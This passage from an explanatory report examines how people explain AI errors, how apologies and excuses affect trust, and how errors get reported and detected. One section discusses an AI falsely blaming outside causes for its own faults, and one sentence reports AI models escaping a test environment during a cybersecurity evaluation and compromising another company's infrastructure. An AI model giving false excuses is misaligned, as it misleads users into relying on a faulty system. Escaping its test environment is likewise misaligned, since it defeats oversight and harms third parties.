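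Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability in each case, as distinct from how much they trust it overall. Suppose the summariser makes errors on 2% of clear scans and 30% of blurred ones, and 20 of the user's 100 contracts are blurred. She should expect about 1.6 errors in the clear contracts and 6 in the blurred ones. If she has time to reread 20 contracts and picks them at random, she will find about 1.5 of the errors. If she rereads the blurred ones, she will find about 6. She relies on the summariser for 80 contracts either way, but her trust is much better calibrated when she rereads the blurred ones.

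Trust also takes longer to regain than to lose. If the user blamed the system for its one error, she would have to see 12 correct summaries in a row before the chance that it is flawed fell back to 10%. She won't see them if she stops using it, so its vendor has a reason to offer an explanation that restores her trust faster.

### Calling a system "AI" or "algorithmic"

An explanation can make people trust a system more than they should. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people trusted an automated aid more when they knew why it might make mistakes, even when that trust was unwarranted. Later researchers have tried to find out which part of an explanation has this effect.

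*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) varied how stable a system's errors seemed. In the first experiment, 286 people forecast the first-year college grades of twelve students, one per round, with the help of a computer system. Half read that the system was "algorithmic" and followed fixed rules, and half read that it was an "AI" system that learned. Everyone saw the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the system was off by more than 20%. After each round, participants rated their confidence in the system's forecast from 0% to 100%.

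Two further experiments used the same design with prices of stocks or cryptocurrencies. The table gives average trust just after the error.

| Forecasts | "AI" system | "Algorithmic" system |
|---|---|---|
| Student grades (Study 1) | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Stock prices (Study 2) | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| Cryptocurrency prices (Study 2) | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| Stock prices (Study 3) | 64.7 | 60.2 |

Participants trusted the "AI" system more than the "algorithmic" system after the same mistake. In the first experiment, they also regained trust in the "AI" system faster, at about 2.4 points per round compared with 1.6.

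Candrian and Scherer explain this with Weiner's dimensions. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how much control the system had over the cause of its error and how likely a similar error was to happen again. The description made no reliable difference to the control ratings, but participants rated the "algorithmic" system about 1.1 points higher on a 7-point scale for the likelihood of a similar error. Participants who thought another error was more likely were also less satisfied with the system.

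This supports the idea that people lose trust when they see an error's cause as lasting, but the evidence is indirect. Candrian and Scherer linked stability to satisfaction, not to trust, and each extra point of stability went with only about 0.11 points less satisfaction. They also measured stability by asking people to predict errors, not to explain them, so a participant could expect the system to fail again without knowing why it failed.

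They also acknowledge that participants may have reacted to the descriptions rather than the words "AI" and "algorithmic". Someone who reads that a system learns has good reason to expect fewer mistakes from it in future. But the two systems here were the same, so at least one group based its expectations on a false description.

The second experiment, with 657 people, tested whether a difficult task excuses a system. All participants read that cryptocurrency prices are less stable than stock prices. The "AI" system had a reliable advantage in trust for stocks but not for cryptocurrencies, so Candrian and Scherer conclude that difficulty removes the effect. This would fit the discounting principle, since a volatile market is an outside reason for a bad forecast. However, the gaps of 7.1 points for stocks and 2.2 points for cryptocurrencies were not reliably different. Satisfaction ratings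 support the conclusion a little better, but that result only just reached statistical significance.

In the third experiment, half of the 561 participants received a short explanation of why the error had happened. The explanation made no difference to their trust just after the error. But trust in the "algorithmic" system then rose by about 1.7 points per round among people who had the explanation, and by 0.9 among those who did not. The explanation had no such effect on trust in the "AI" system.

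An explanation may help most when people would otherwise assume that a fault is permanent, but Candrian and Scherer did not measure whether people saw the fault that way in this experiment. The forecasts were also nearly perfect after the error, which gave people a good reason to regain trust. The explanation may only have made them more open to noticing the improvement. If the system had kept making mistakes, that openness might have disappeared, or it might have led people to trust a bad system for longer.

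Berger and colleagues (2021) and Reich and colleagues (2023) more directly varied an algorithm's ability to learn. They found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm that makes mistakes if they saw that it could learn. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants believed that a forecasting model was worse than people at learning from mistakes, and showing that an algorithm can learn addresses that belief.

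Whether the extra reliance is wise depends on what the system learns from. A language model's developer may train a better version next month, but the model usually does not change when one user corrects it. A user who hears that her summariser "learns" may wrongly think that pointing out the missing "not" has fixed the problem.

### Apologies that accept or shift the blame

AI systems can also explain their own errors, often as part of an apology. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people play an investment game with advice from an AI agent. The game had five rounds of eight choices so the researchers could track trust as it grew, fell after bad advice and recovered after an apology.

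In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), half the participants had a human-like agent, which had a picture of a person and called itself "I". The other half had a machine-like agent, which had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. The agent either accepted full responsibility for its bad advice or put part of the blame on something external, such as an abnormality in the environment.

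Trust in the human-like agent recovered better when it blamed itself, and trust in the machine-like agent recovered better when it blamed something else. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that people may think a machine's competence is fixed, but expect a human-like agent to adapt as a person would. If so, people would take "it was my fault" from a machine as a sign of a permanent defect, but take the same words from a human-like agent as a sign that it will do better. Anthropomorphism would then affect trust by changing how permanent an internal fault seems.

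A 2026 paper in *AI & Society* also found an advantage in blaming outside causes. According to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI, participants in two experiments estimated either weights, which have a correct answer, or attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. They received advice from an AI system or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a serious error and, in most versions, apologised.

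The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears advice of 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. After an error and an apology, the average weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. In the task with correct answers, an apology that blamed outside factors restored reliance better than one that blamed the AI's own limits. The AI also gained more from blaming outside factors than the human expert did. In the task about attractiveness, adding a cause to the apology did not reliably help.

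The "inside" and "outside" explanations that participants compared were more alike than their labels suggest. In the inside version, the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. In the outside version, the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. Someone who believed either explanation should expect trouble with similar images and have no new reason to doubt the AI's results on others. To an engineer, the outside explanation might describe a gap in the training data, which is a lasting weakness of the system. The greater reliance may therefore have come from feeling that the AI was not to blame, rather than from expecting it to make fewer errors.

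Explaining the error in the apology also had no significant effect on participants' confidence in the AI's advice, even in the weight task, where it improved reliance. Measuring only self-reported confidence would not have revealed that improvement.

In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) reported nearly the opposite result to Kim and Song. They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil and getting advice that conflicted with what they knew. The AI doctor then explained either that it had retrieved inaccurate information or that the user had given it too little. It appeared either as a human-like character or in an ordinary ChatGPT window, and offered either factual guidance or emotional support.

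The table gives average trust after the explanation, from 1 to 7.

| AI doctor | Blamed itself | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| Ordinary chat window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| Offered factual guidance | 4.00 | 3.54 |
| Offered emotional support | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Trust was slightly higher overall when the AI blamed itself (3.99 against 3.77). Average trust was about 4 in almost every condition, and was clearly lower only when a machine-like or unsympathetic AI blamed the user. Chen and colleagues conclude that a human-like AI doctor does better when it blames an outside cause and a machine-like one does better when it blames itself. But the human-like doctor gained only 0.05 points from blaming the user, which is too little to recommend it.

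The result may differ from Kim and Song's because of who or what the AI blamed. Blaming an unusual market doesn't fault the user, but blaming her for not giving enough information holds her responsible for a mistake that she may think the doctor should have prevented by asking a question. In Weiner's terms, both causes are outside the AI, but the user could have controlled only the second.

None of the explanations restored much trust in the AI doctor. Average trust was 5.35 before the bad advice, 3.19 after it and 3.88 after the explanation. Every participant received some kind of explanation and support, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have recovered without an explanation.

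Mahmood and colleagues had 37 people order goods from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, then found the right item on the second attempt. One assistant offered no apology, while the other four apologised, seriously or casually, and either took the blame or put it on their engineers.

Participants rated the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame as more intelligent than one that apologised just as seriously but blamed its engineers (4.22 out of 5 against 3.61). The assistant that blamed its engineers also scored lower on participants' willingness to use it in future than the one that did not apologise at all (3.24 against 3.81).

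In the successful apology, the assistant admitted a recurring weakness, saying that it sometimes had difficulty with words that sound the same. On the simplest version of Weiner's theory, participants should have preferred to hear about a one-off mistake by the engineers. But the admission matched what they had just seen and helped them see when to be careful. The excuse did neither, and it included a statement that the engineers often updated the system, which gave participants little reason to expect fewer errors.

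In *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, a master's thesis on decisions by teams of humans and AI, Liao (2026) also found that an AI that apologised kept more trust by blaming itself than by blaming something else. Neither apology fully restored trust. After the AI apologised, participants gave it more of the responsibility and its human teammates less, whichever explanation it offered. An AI with little power in the team received more of the responsibility when it blamed something else than when it blamed itself.

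The results of these apology studies conflict, so they don't yet support a rule such as "machines should blame the situation". The "external" causes in the studies included a market, missing data, a user and a team of engineers, and the excuses that worked best blamed things rather than people. This pattern may be a coincidence, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and measures. To test it, researchers would need to show every participant the same error and change only who or what the AI blames.

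### Restored trust and calibrated trust

Most apology studies treat a return of trust as success, but a system that still makes errors may not deserve that trust. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment that shows this difference clearly. In it, 300 people judged a simulated AI's labels for 30 images of either shapes or animals. Some labels were for familiar things, such as a rectangle or a dog. Others were almost impossible for participants to check, such as those for a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape invented for the study.

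The AI was right on 80% of the first ten images, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four of the five groups received a message in which the AI apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The fifth group received no message.

On a 7-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals during the inaccurate phase. Announcing an update was most effective, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did and higher than it had been at the start. A promise did little more than no message. An apology did better than a denial, which did worst. Some participants saw the denial as deceptive because they had watched the AI misidentify familiar things.

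Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update message attributed the errors to a cause outside the AI, but a faulty model seems about as internal a cause as an AI can have. It makes more sense to say that the message made the cause seem temporary rather than stable, because it implies that the faulty part is gone. The message reassures people as an outside excuse would, without denying responsibility.

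But there was no update. The AI was equally accurate for every group, so the differences in trust came from the messages, not its performance. A questionnaire score can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 80%, so the study does not show which group's trust best matched the AI's accuracy. Still, if an AI only returns to its earlier accuracy after a long run of errors, people have no reason to trust it more than they did at first. If the update had been real, participants would have been right to judge the new model separately from the old one.

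Participants were better at using evidence they could check. If the AI had just identified a familiar image correctly, the odds that they accepted its label for an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This is sensible if the AI's accuracy on the two kinds of image is correlated, but can mislead people if it isn't. For instance, a user may be able to check the names and dates in a summary, but getting those right is poor evidence that the AI hasn't dropped a "not" somewhere.

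Which explanation seems best also depends on how researchers measure success. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, and they generally preferred the ones that explained the error. People can prefer an apology without relying on the chatbot that gives it. In a 2026 experiment with 261 people, described by TU Dortmund, human-like responses and explanations of how the system worked restored stated trust about equally after a failure, but people who received explanations were more likely to keep using the system.

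Continued use is better evidence of reliance than a rating, but neither shows whether people rely on the system when they should. If the system still has the fault, the explanation that best keeps people using it may do the most harm. Researchers can measure calibration by making the system right in some cases and wrong in others, then checking whether an explanation helps people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

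Repeated errors should make any explanation less convincing. An article by the World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to be trustworthy. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. People have good reason to react this way. If the contract summariser made three errors in 12 summaries, and the user had no reason to blame the scans, the chance that it was flawed would rise from 10% to about 95%.

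People can draw such conclusions only if they find out about the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this with AI assistants based on language models. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade students in the fifth.

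Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, people followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from a good record. People's trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

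By contrast, nearly all the apology experiments begin once the user knows something has gone wrong. A user who never notices the missing "not" has no error to explain, so her trust stays where it started, for example at an expected error rate of 3.8%. An honest explanation could help her most by pointing out an error she would otherwise have missed, even though this would lower her trust.

### When a false excuse works

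Blaming an outside cause sometimes restores reliance, so a company may be tempted to do it even when the claim is false. Suppose the summariser is flawed and makes errors in 20% of summaries. After the missing "not", it tells the user that the scan was blurred. She believes this and still expects errors in 3.8% of clear scans, so she stops rereading them. The usual measures of trust repair would count the apology as a success, but in 100 contracts she gets about 20 errors when she expects about four.

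If blur really caused the error, the excuse would have kept her from giving up on a good system and led her to check the right contracts. But a false excuse would use the same words. If every system blames every error on the scan, the excuse carries no information, so she should ignore it and put the chance of a flaw at 53%. It should change her mind only if she has reason to think sound systems offer it more often than flawed ones, for example because an independent check of the scan has confirmed the blur.

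According to OwnYourAI, the *AI & Society* paper considers whether an AI may blame outside factors when it is at fault. It suggests that this could be permissible in some cases where kindness matters more than strict honesty, such as keeping users of a navigation aid calm in a high-stakes situation. Calming a driver makes her safer, but if the aid is faulty, an excuse that restores her reliance also makes her more likely to follow its next wrong instruction. The aid could calm her just as well without giving a false account of the error, by telling her to slow down and follow the road signs.

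An AI can also give a false excuse without anyone intending to deceive. Its explanation may leave out the real cause, as in the hint experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe. The summariser, for example, may attribute its error to the scan just because that is a plausible thing to write. Training on users' approval could make this worse if users reward the excuses they find most reassuring.

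Running the contract again with a clear scan is a weak test of whether the poor scan caused the error, just as one successful retry is a weak test of a reworded request. If a flawed summariser makes errors at random, a correct second attempt should lower the user's estimated probability that the system is flawed only from 53% to 48%.

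## How the chosen explanation affects the reporting of errors

A user who finds that the summariser has dropped a "not" can correct the summary and carry on, or she can report the error. If she doesn't report it, the vendor may never learn about it. How she explains the error affects whether she thinks it is worth reporting.

### The steps from an error to a report

Before the vendor hears about an error, a user has to:

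1. notice it
2. judge that it is wrong, and not just odd or acceptable
3. explain it in a way that makes it seem worth reporting
4. believe that a report would do some good
5. find somewhere to send the report

Few errors are likely to get through all five steps. Suppose 1,000 users receive a summary without the "not" and 300 of them notice. Of these, 240 think it is an error and not a harmless simplification. A quarter of the 240, or 60 people, decide that the summariser has a fault the vendor could fix, and 30 of them think the vendor would act on a report. If 10 of those 30 find the right form and fill it in, the vendor receives 10 reports about 1,000 errors. If half of the 240 had blamed a fixable fault, instead of a quarter, the vendor would have received 20.

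Even the first two steps are hard with chatbots. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about chatbots that manipulate their users. Participants read eleven scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for giving up their medication.

Participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 manipulative replies on average. The study also gives a higher overall rate of 83%, which may include people who recognised the manipulation only after the interviewer had defined it. Nearly everyone noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only half noticed excessive flattery. One participant felt that a chatbot's personal question had "crossed a line" but did not call it manipulative. Others saw something strange and assumed "that's probably just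 how the LLM works".

### Explanations that discourage a report

A user who knows the missing "not" is an error can still explain it in a way that gives her little reason to report it.

| Her explanation | Why she may not tell the vendor |
|---|---|
| "My request was badly worded" | She thinks the fault is hers and that she can fix it herself |
| "It was a one-off glitch" | She doesn't expect it to happen again |
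| "AI is just like that" | She expects it to happen again but thinks nobody can change it |
| "The scan was faint" | She tells the colleague who made the scan |
| "It's bad with negatives, and the vendor could fix that" | She has a good reason to report it |

In Weiner's terms, an error seems most worth reporting when its cause is stable and someone other than the user can control it. But users often lack the evidence to judge whether either condition holds. If a summariser drops the "not" in one summary out of ten, almost everyone who sees the error once will take it for a one-off glitch.

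Participants in Shi and colleagues' study gave several of these explanations. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 blamed nobody. When a chatbot supplied dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people held the user responsible for being taken in by flattery. One participant said, "I don't know who to blame", and another wondered whether the manipulation was just a "technical issue". People who are unsure who is to blame may also not know whom to report the error to.

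Some participants also doubted that they could change anything. "The only thing I can do is not use it," one said of a politically slanted chatbot. Others planned to check answers elsewhere or tell the chatbot to stop advertising. These precautions are sensible, but they protect only one user and don't alert the developer to the problem. However, the interviewers had asked what users could do for themselves, so the answers don't show how many people would have reported the problem if someone had suggested it. Manipulation may also look more deliberate than a dropped "not", which would make a company easier to blame.

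### Complaints about products and services

Consumer researchers have studied how people's explanations for failures affect their complaints, mostly for products and services that don't use AI. Folkes (1984), *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure*, applied Weiner's dimensions to failed products. People who thought the cause was stable preferred a refund to a replacement, which makes sense if they expected the replacement to fail too. People who thought the firm caused the failure felt it owed them a refund and an apology. They were angriest, and most wanted to hurt the firm's business, when they thought it could have prevented the failure.

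Folkes, Koletsky and Graham tested similar ideas in 1987 by surveying airline passengers whose flights were late. Passengers were more inclined to complain if they thought that the airline could have prevented the delay and that its cause was likely to persist. They were also less willing to fly with the airline again.

The second result is a problem for anyone who relies on complaints. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "voice", or complaining, and "exit", or leaving. A user who thinks her summariser will always be bad with negatives can switch to a rival in minutes without telling the vendor why. People who attribute an AI error to a fixed trait may therefore be especially likely to leave and no more likely to report the error. They have more reason to report it if they think the vendor could fix the fault, or if their employer requires them to keep using the tool.

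Other research suggests that companies face less criticism when customers blame themselves. In *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality* (2016), a study of 366 consumers, people judged a brand most harshly when it had caused the failure, less harshly when a natural disaster had, and least harshly when the consumer had. The study measured opinions of the brand, though, not complaints.

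Self-blame may be more common when people serve themselves through software. *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations* describes an experiment on airline and bank failures in which online customers blamed themselves more than offline customers did. Someone who types a request to a chatbot plays a larger part in the result than someone who books a flight on a website, so self-blame could discourage even more reports of AI errors. This is a guess, because a chatbot also makes more choices of its own than a booking form does.

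A company may explain a failure differently from the customer who complains about it. In 1986, Folkes and Kotsos found that drivers tended to blame mechanics when a car broke down after a repair, while mechanics were more likely to blame the drivers. A vendor could similarly read a report about a missing "not" and conclude that the user had uploaded a bad scan. Users who expect this response have less reason to report errors.

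For AI systems, the link between how people explain errors and whether they report them is mostly an inference from this research. Studies of AI errors have usually measured blame, trust or willingness to use the system again. Renier and colleagues' participants wanted an algorithm improved after an error more than they wanted a human trained, which suggests that many people see AI errors as fixable. But agreeing with a questionnaire statement takes much less effort than filling in an error report. A better test would give users a summariser with a working "report a problem" button, suggest different causes for the same error and count how many people press the button.

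### When a report could bring blame on the reporter

A customer usually risks nothing by complaining about a product, but an employee who reports an AI error may be admitting that she failed to check the AI's work or should not have used it for that task. Research in medicine and aviation suggests that this kind of risk keeps people from reporting errors.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse managers and colleagues had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. The rates differed about tenfold between units. Interviews suggested that staff in some units talked openly about mistakes, while staff in others expected punishment and hid them. The units with higher rates had probably revealed more of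 their errors rather than made more.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. Still, it is a reason not to measure safety by the number of reports. A law firm that receives no reports about its summariser may have an excellent summariser, or its staff may be afraid to report errors.

Safety specialists say an organisation has a "just culture" if it does not punish people for honest mistakes but still holds them to account for recklessness. American aviation applies a version of this idea. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them within ten days.

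Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported from punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received about 980 reports in the following year, up from about 15 the year before. Controllers could also now be penalised for failing to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection from blame alone.

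Overseers of AI systems may also need protection from blame when they report errors. In Nyilasy and colleagues' lending experiments, participants held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI. An overseer who expects to be blamed has a reason to correct an error quietly and call it a glitch. But reporting an AI's error doesn't get a colleague into trouble, which could make AI errors easier to report than human ones. Both effects are plausible, and the experiments can't show which is stronger because participants judged responsibility and had no error to report.

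### What reporting forms ask about the cause

Someone who has decided to report an AI error still has to find the right form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know about existing options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each company. Ordinary users probably know even less about where to report errors.

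Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many organisations. The table compares it with five of the forms they surveyed. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, and MITRE ATLAS focuses on security threats to AI systems.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Allows anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
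| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 existing systems allow anonymous reports, which is a drawback for employees who fear blame. Developers can act faster on a detailed report, but people are more likely to finish a short form.

The terms on the forms also imply different things about cause. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy, such as one on safety or security, and an "incident" as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. A user can report an incident without knowing why it happened, but to report a flaw she has to suspect that something about the system made the error possible. If she thinks the error was a fluke, she may decide that she has nothing to report. Some forms accept only one kind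 of problem, while FLARE-AI accepts both flaws and incidents, as well as hazards that have not yet harmed anyone.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. None requires the user to decide whether the system or the situation is to blame, which is sensible because a user who sees one bad summary can rarely tell.

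A form can instead collect facts that help someone else find the cause. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. In the case of the missing "not", these details would help an engineer check whether the model or one vendor's system prompt caused the error.

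The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its questions cover the data and input, the model, and the task and output, so a report can record several possible causes without choosing between them. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories and separates reporting an incident from explaining it. People who submit a story name the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and analysts can later classify the technical failure as known or only possible.

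Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports. A better form can help people who already want to report an error, but it will do little for a user who blames her own prompt and never looks for a form.

### Legal duties to report

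The European Union's AI Act requires some reports, but mainly from providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, which reproduces the law's text, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights.

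Once the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident, the provider has at most 15 days to report it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73 doesn't require the cause to be a lasting fault, so a provider can't avoid reporting just by calling the incident a one-off. An indirect contribution from the system also counts. But the provider makes the first judgement about the causal link, and it has an interest in blaming the customer's data or a careless operator. This is limited to some extent because a "reasonable likelihood" of a link is enough to require a report.

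After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This matters for AI because a company can change a system prompt within hours, which erases some of the evidence about what went wrong unless the company keeps the old version.

It is unclear how far Article 73 currently applies. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and an amending law that took effect on 27 July did not change that date (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the law postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the reporting duty as applicable since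 August 2026 for some of these products, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the obligations for high-risk systems as moving to 2027 and 2028. Systems on the market before the later dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Since August 2025, these providers have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

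On this form, providers must give a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. They must also describe related patterns, including near misses. Providers therefore have to report on both the situation and the system. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which fits the idea of a just culture.

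In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents.

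The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices in response. The companies can answer without first deciding whether the model or the test environment was to blame.

These duties will rarely apply to an error like the missing "not", because a contract summariser would not usually count as high-risk and an error that someone catches before signing the contract harms nobody. The summariser's vendor will therefore depend mainly on users who choose to report such errors.

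## How the chosen explanation affects the detection of recurring failures

A recurring failure is an error that a system repeats under identifiable conditions. Even if users report every error they find, someone has to notice that several of them are instances of the same failure. That is hard for an overseer, who sees only a small part of the system's work.

Suppose the summariser drops the "not" from 40% of clauses where an exception follows it, such as "the supplier may not assign this agreement unless the customer consents". Clauses of this kind make up 2% of its work, and it makes errors on 1% of the rest. A reviewer who checks 50 clauses will see an average of one such clause and 0.4 dropped-"not" errors. About 67% of reviewers will see no such error and 27% will see exactly one, so about 94% will see at most one.

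The table compares a single reviewer with ten reviewers who pool their results.

| | One reviewer, 50 clauses | Ten reviewers, 500 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with an exception | 1 | 10 |
| Expected errors on these clauses | 0.4 | 4 |
| Expected errors on other clauses | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Chance of at least two errors on clauses with an exception | 6% | 91% |

When the ten reviewers pool their errors, they have about nine, and fewer than half involve an exception, so they also have to compare error rates to find the pattern. The rates are 4 in 10 for clauses with an exception and about 5 in 490 for the others.

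### Two explanations that hide the pattern

Three or four of the ten reviewers will probably each see an error on a clause with an exception. One may blame a faint scan, another a colleague's six-word limit and a third bad luck. Each explanation is reasonable for a single error, but if the reviewers all accept their own explanations and look no further, nobody will compare the clauses.

A firm that decides the summariser is unreliable also stops looking too early for the conditions under which it fails. In 1,000 clauses, the summariser makes about 18 errors, 8 of them on the 20 clauses with an exception. A firm that knows about this pattern can catch all 8 by carefully rereading those 20 clauses, while one that only distrusts the summariser in general would have to reread about 450 clauses at random to catch as many.

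The most useful explanation names both the system and the situation, such as "this summariser fails on this kind of clause." It is like the interaction between system and input in the variance split. Finding it requires comparing results across many clauses, the sort of comparison Kelley's covariation model describes.

### Learning when a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn from experience when an AI fails. Participants played an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

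In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour made no difference. Her first rule was too narrow, but distrusting every small shape would have been too broad. Reviewers make similar mistakes when they blame an error on one faint scan or distrust the whole summariser.

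Participants earned less when Marvin's failures followed a more complicated rule, such as failing on red squares and on small circles. Unpredictable errors also made learning harder. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule, whether on 70%, 85% or 100% of them, the share of participants making the best choice rose as the game went on. When he failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, that share stayed close to 50%.

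The summariser also makes errors on both sides of the rule, although its 1% error rate on ordinary clauses is much lower than Marvin's 15%. A reviewer has a harder job than the players did, partly because she learns of an error only if she catches it. The players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that fluent wording and the effort of checking help conceal language models' errors. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who were not trying, which may make learning look easier than it is.

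People who know what triggers a failure can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers rigged AIs in a combat game to fail in specific situations. One AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could use their own units to lure the enemy elsewhere. Similarly, a lawyer who knows that the summariser has trouble with exceptions could put the exception in a separate sentence before asking for a summary.

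An update can make what users have learned about an AI's errors out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) discusses how to update an AI while keeping that knowledge valid. In related research, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version could make people and AI perform worse together if it made new errors where users had learned to trust it. If a developer replaces a model every few months, its overseers therefore have to keep checking their rules for when to trust it.

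Anthis and colleagues, who had participants bid to use a diagram tool, suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly people can see where a system succeeds and fails. People readily rely on calculators, even though a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's. Participants could notice failures on the simplest diagrams about as easily as failures on the most complex ones, which might explain why their bids were so similar. The researchers proposed this explanation after the experiment and have yet to test it by making some patterns harder to learn than others. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

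### Telling people where a system fails

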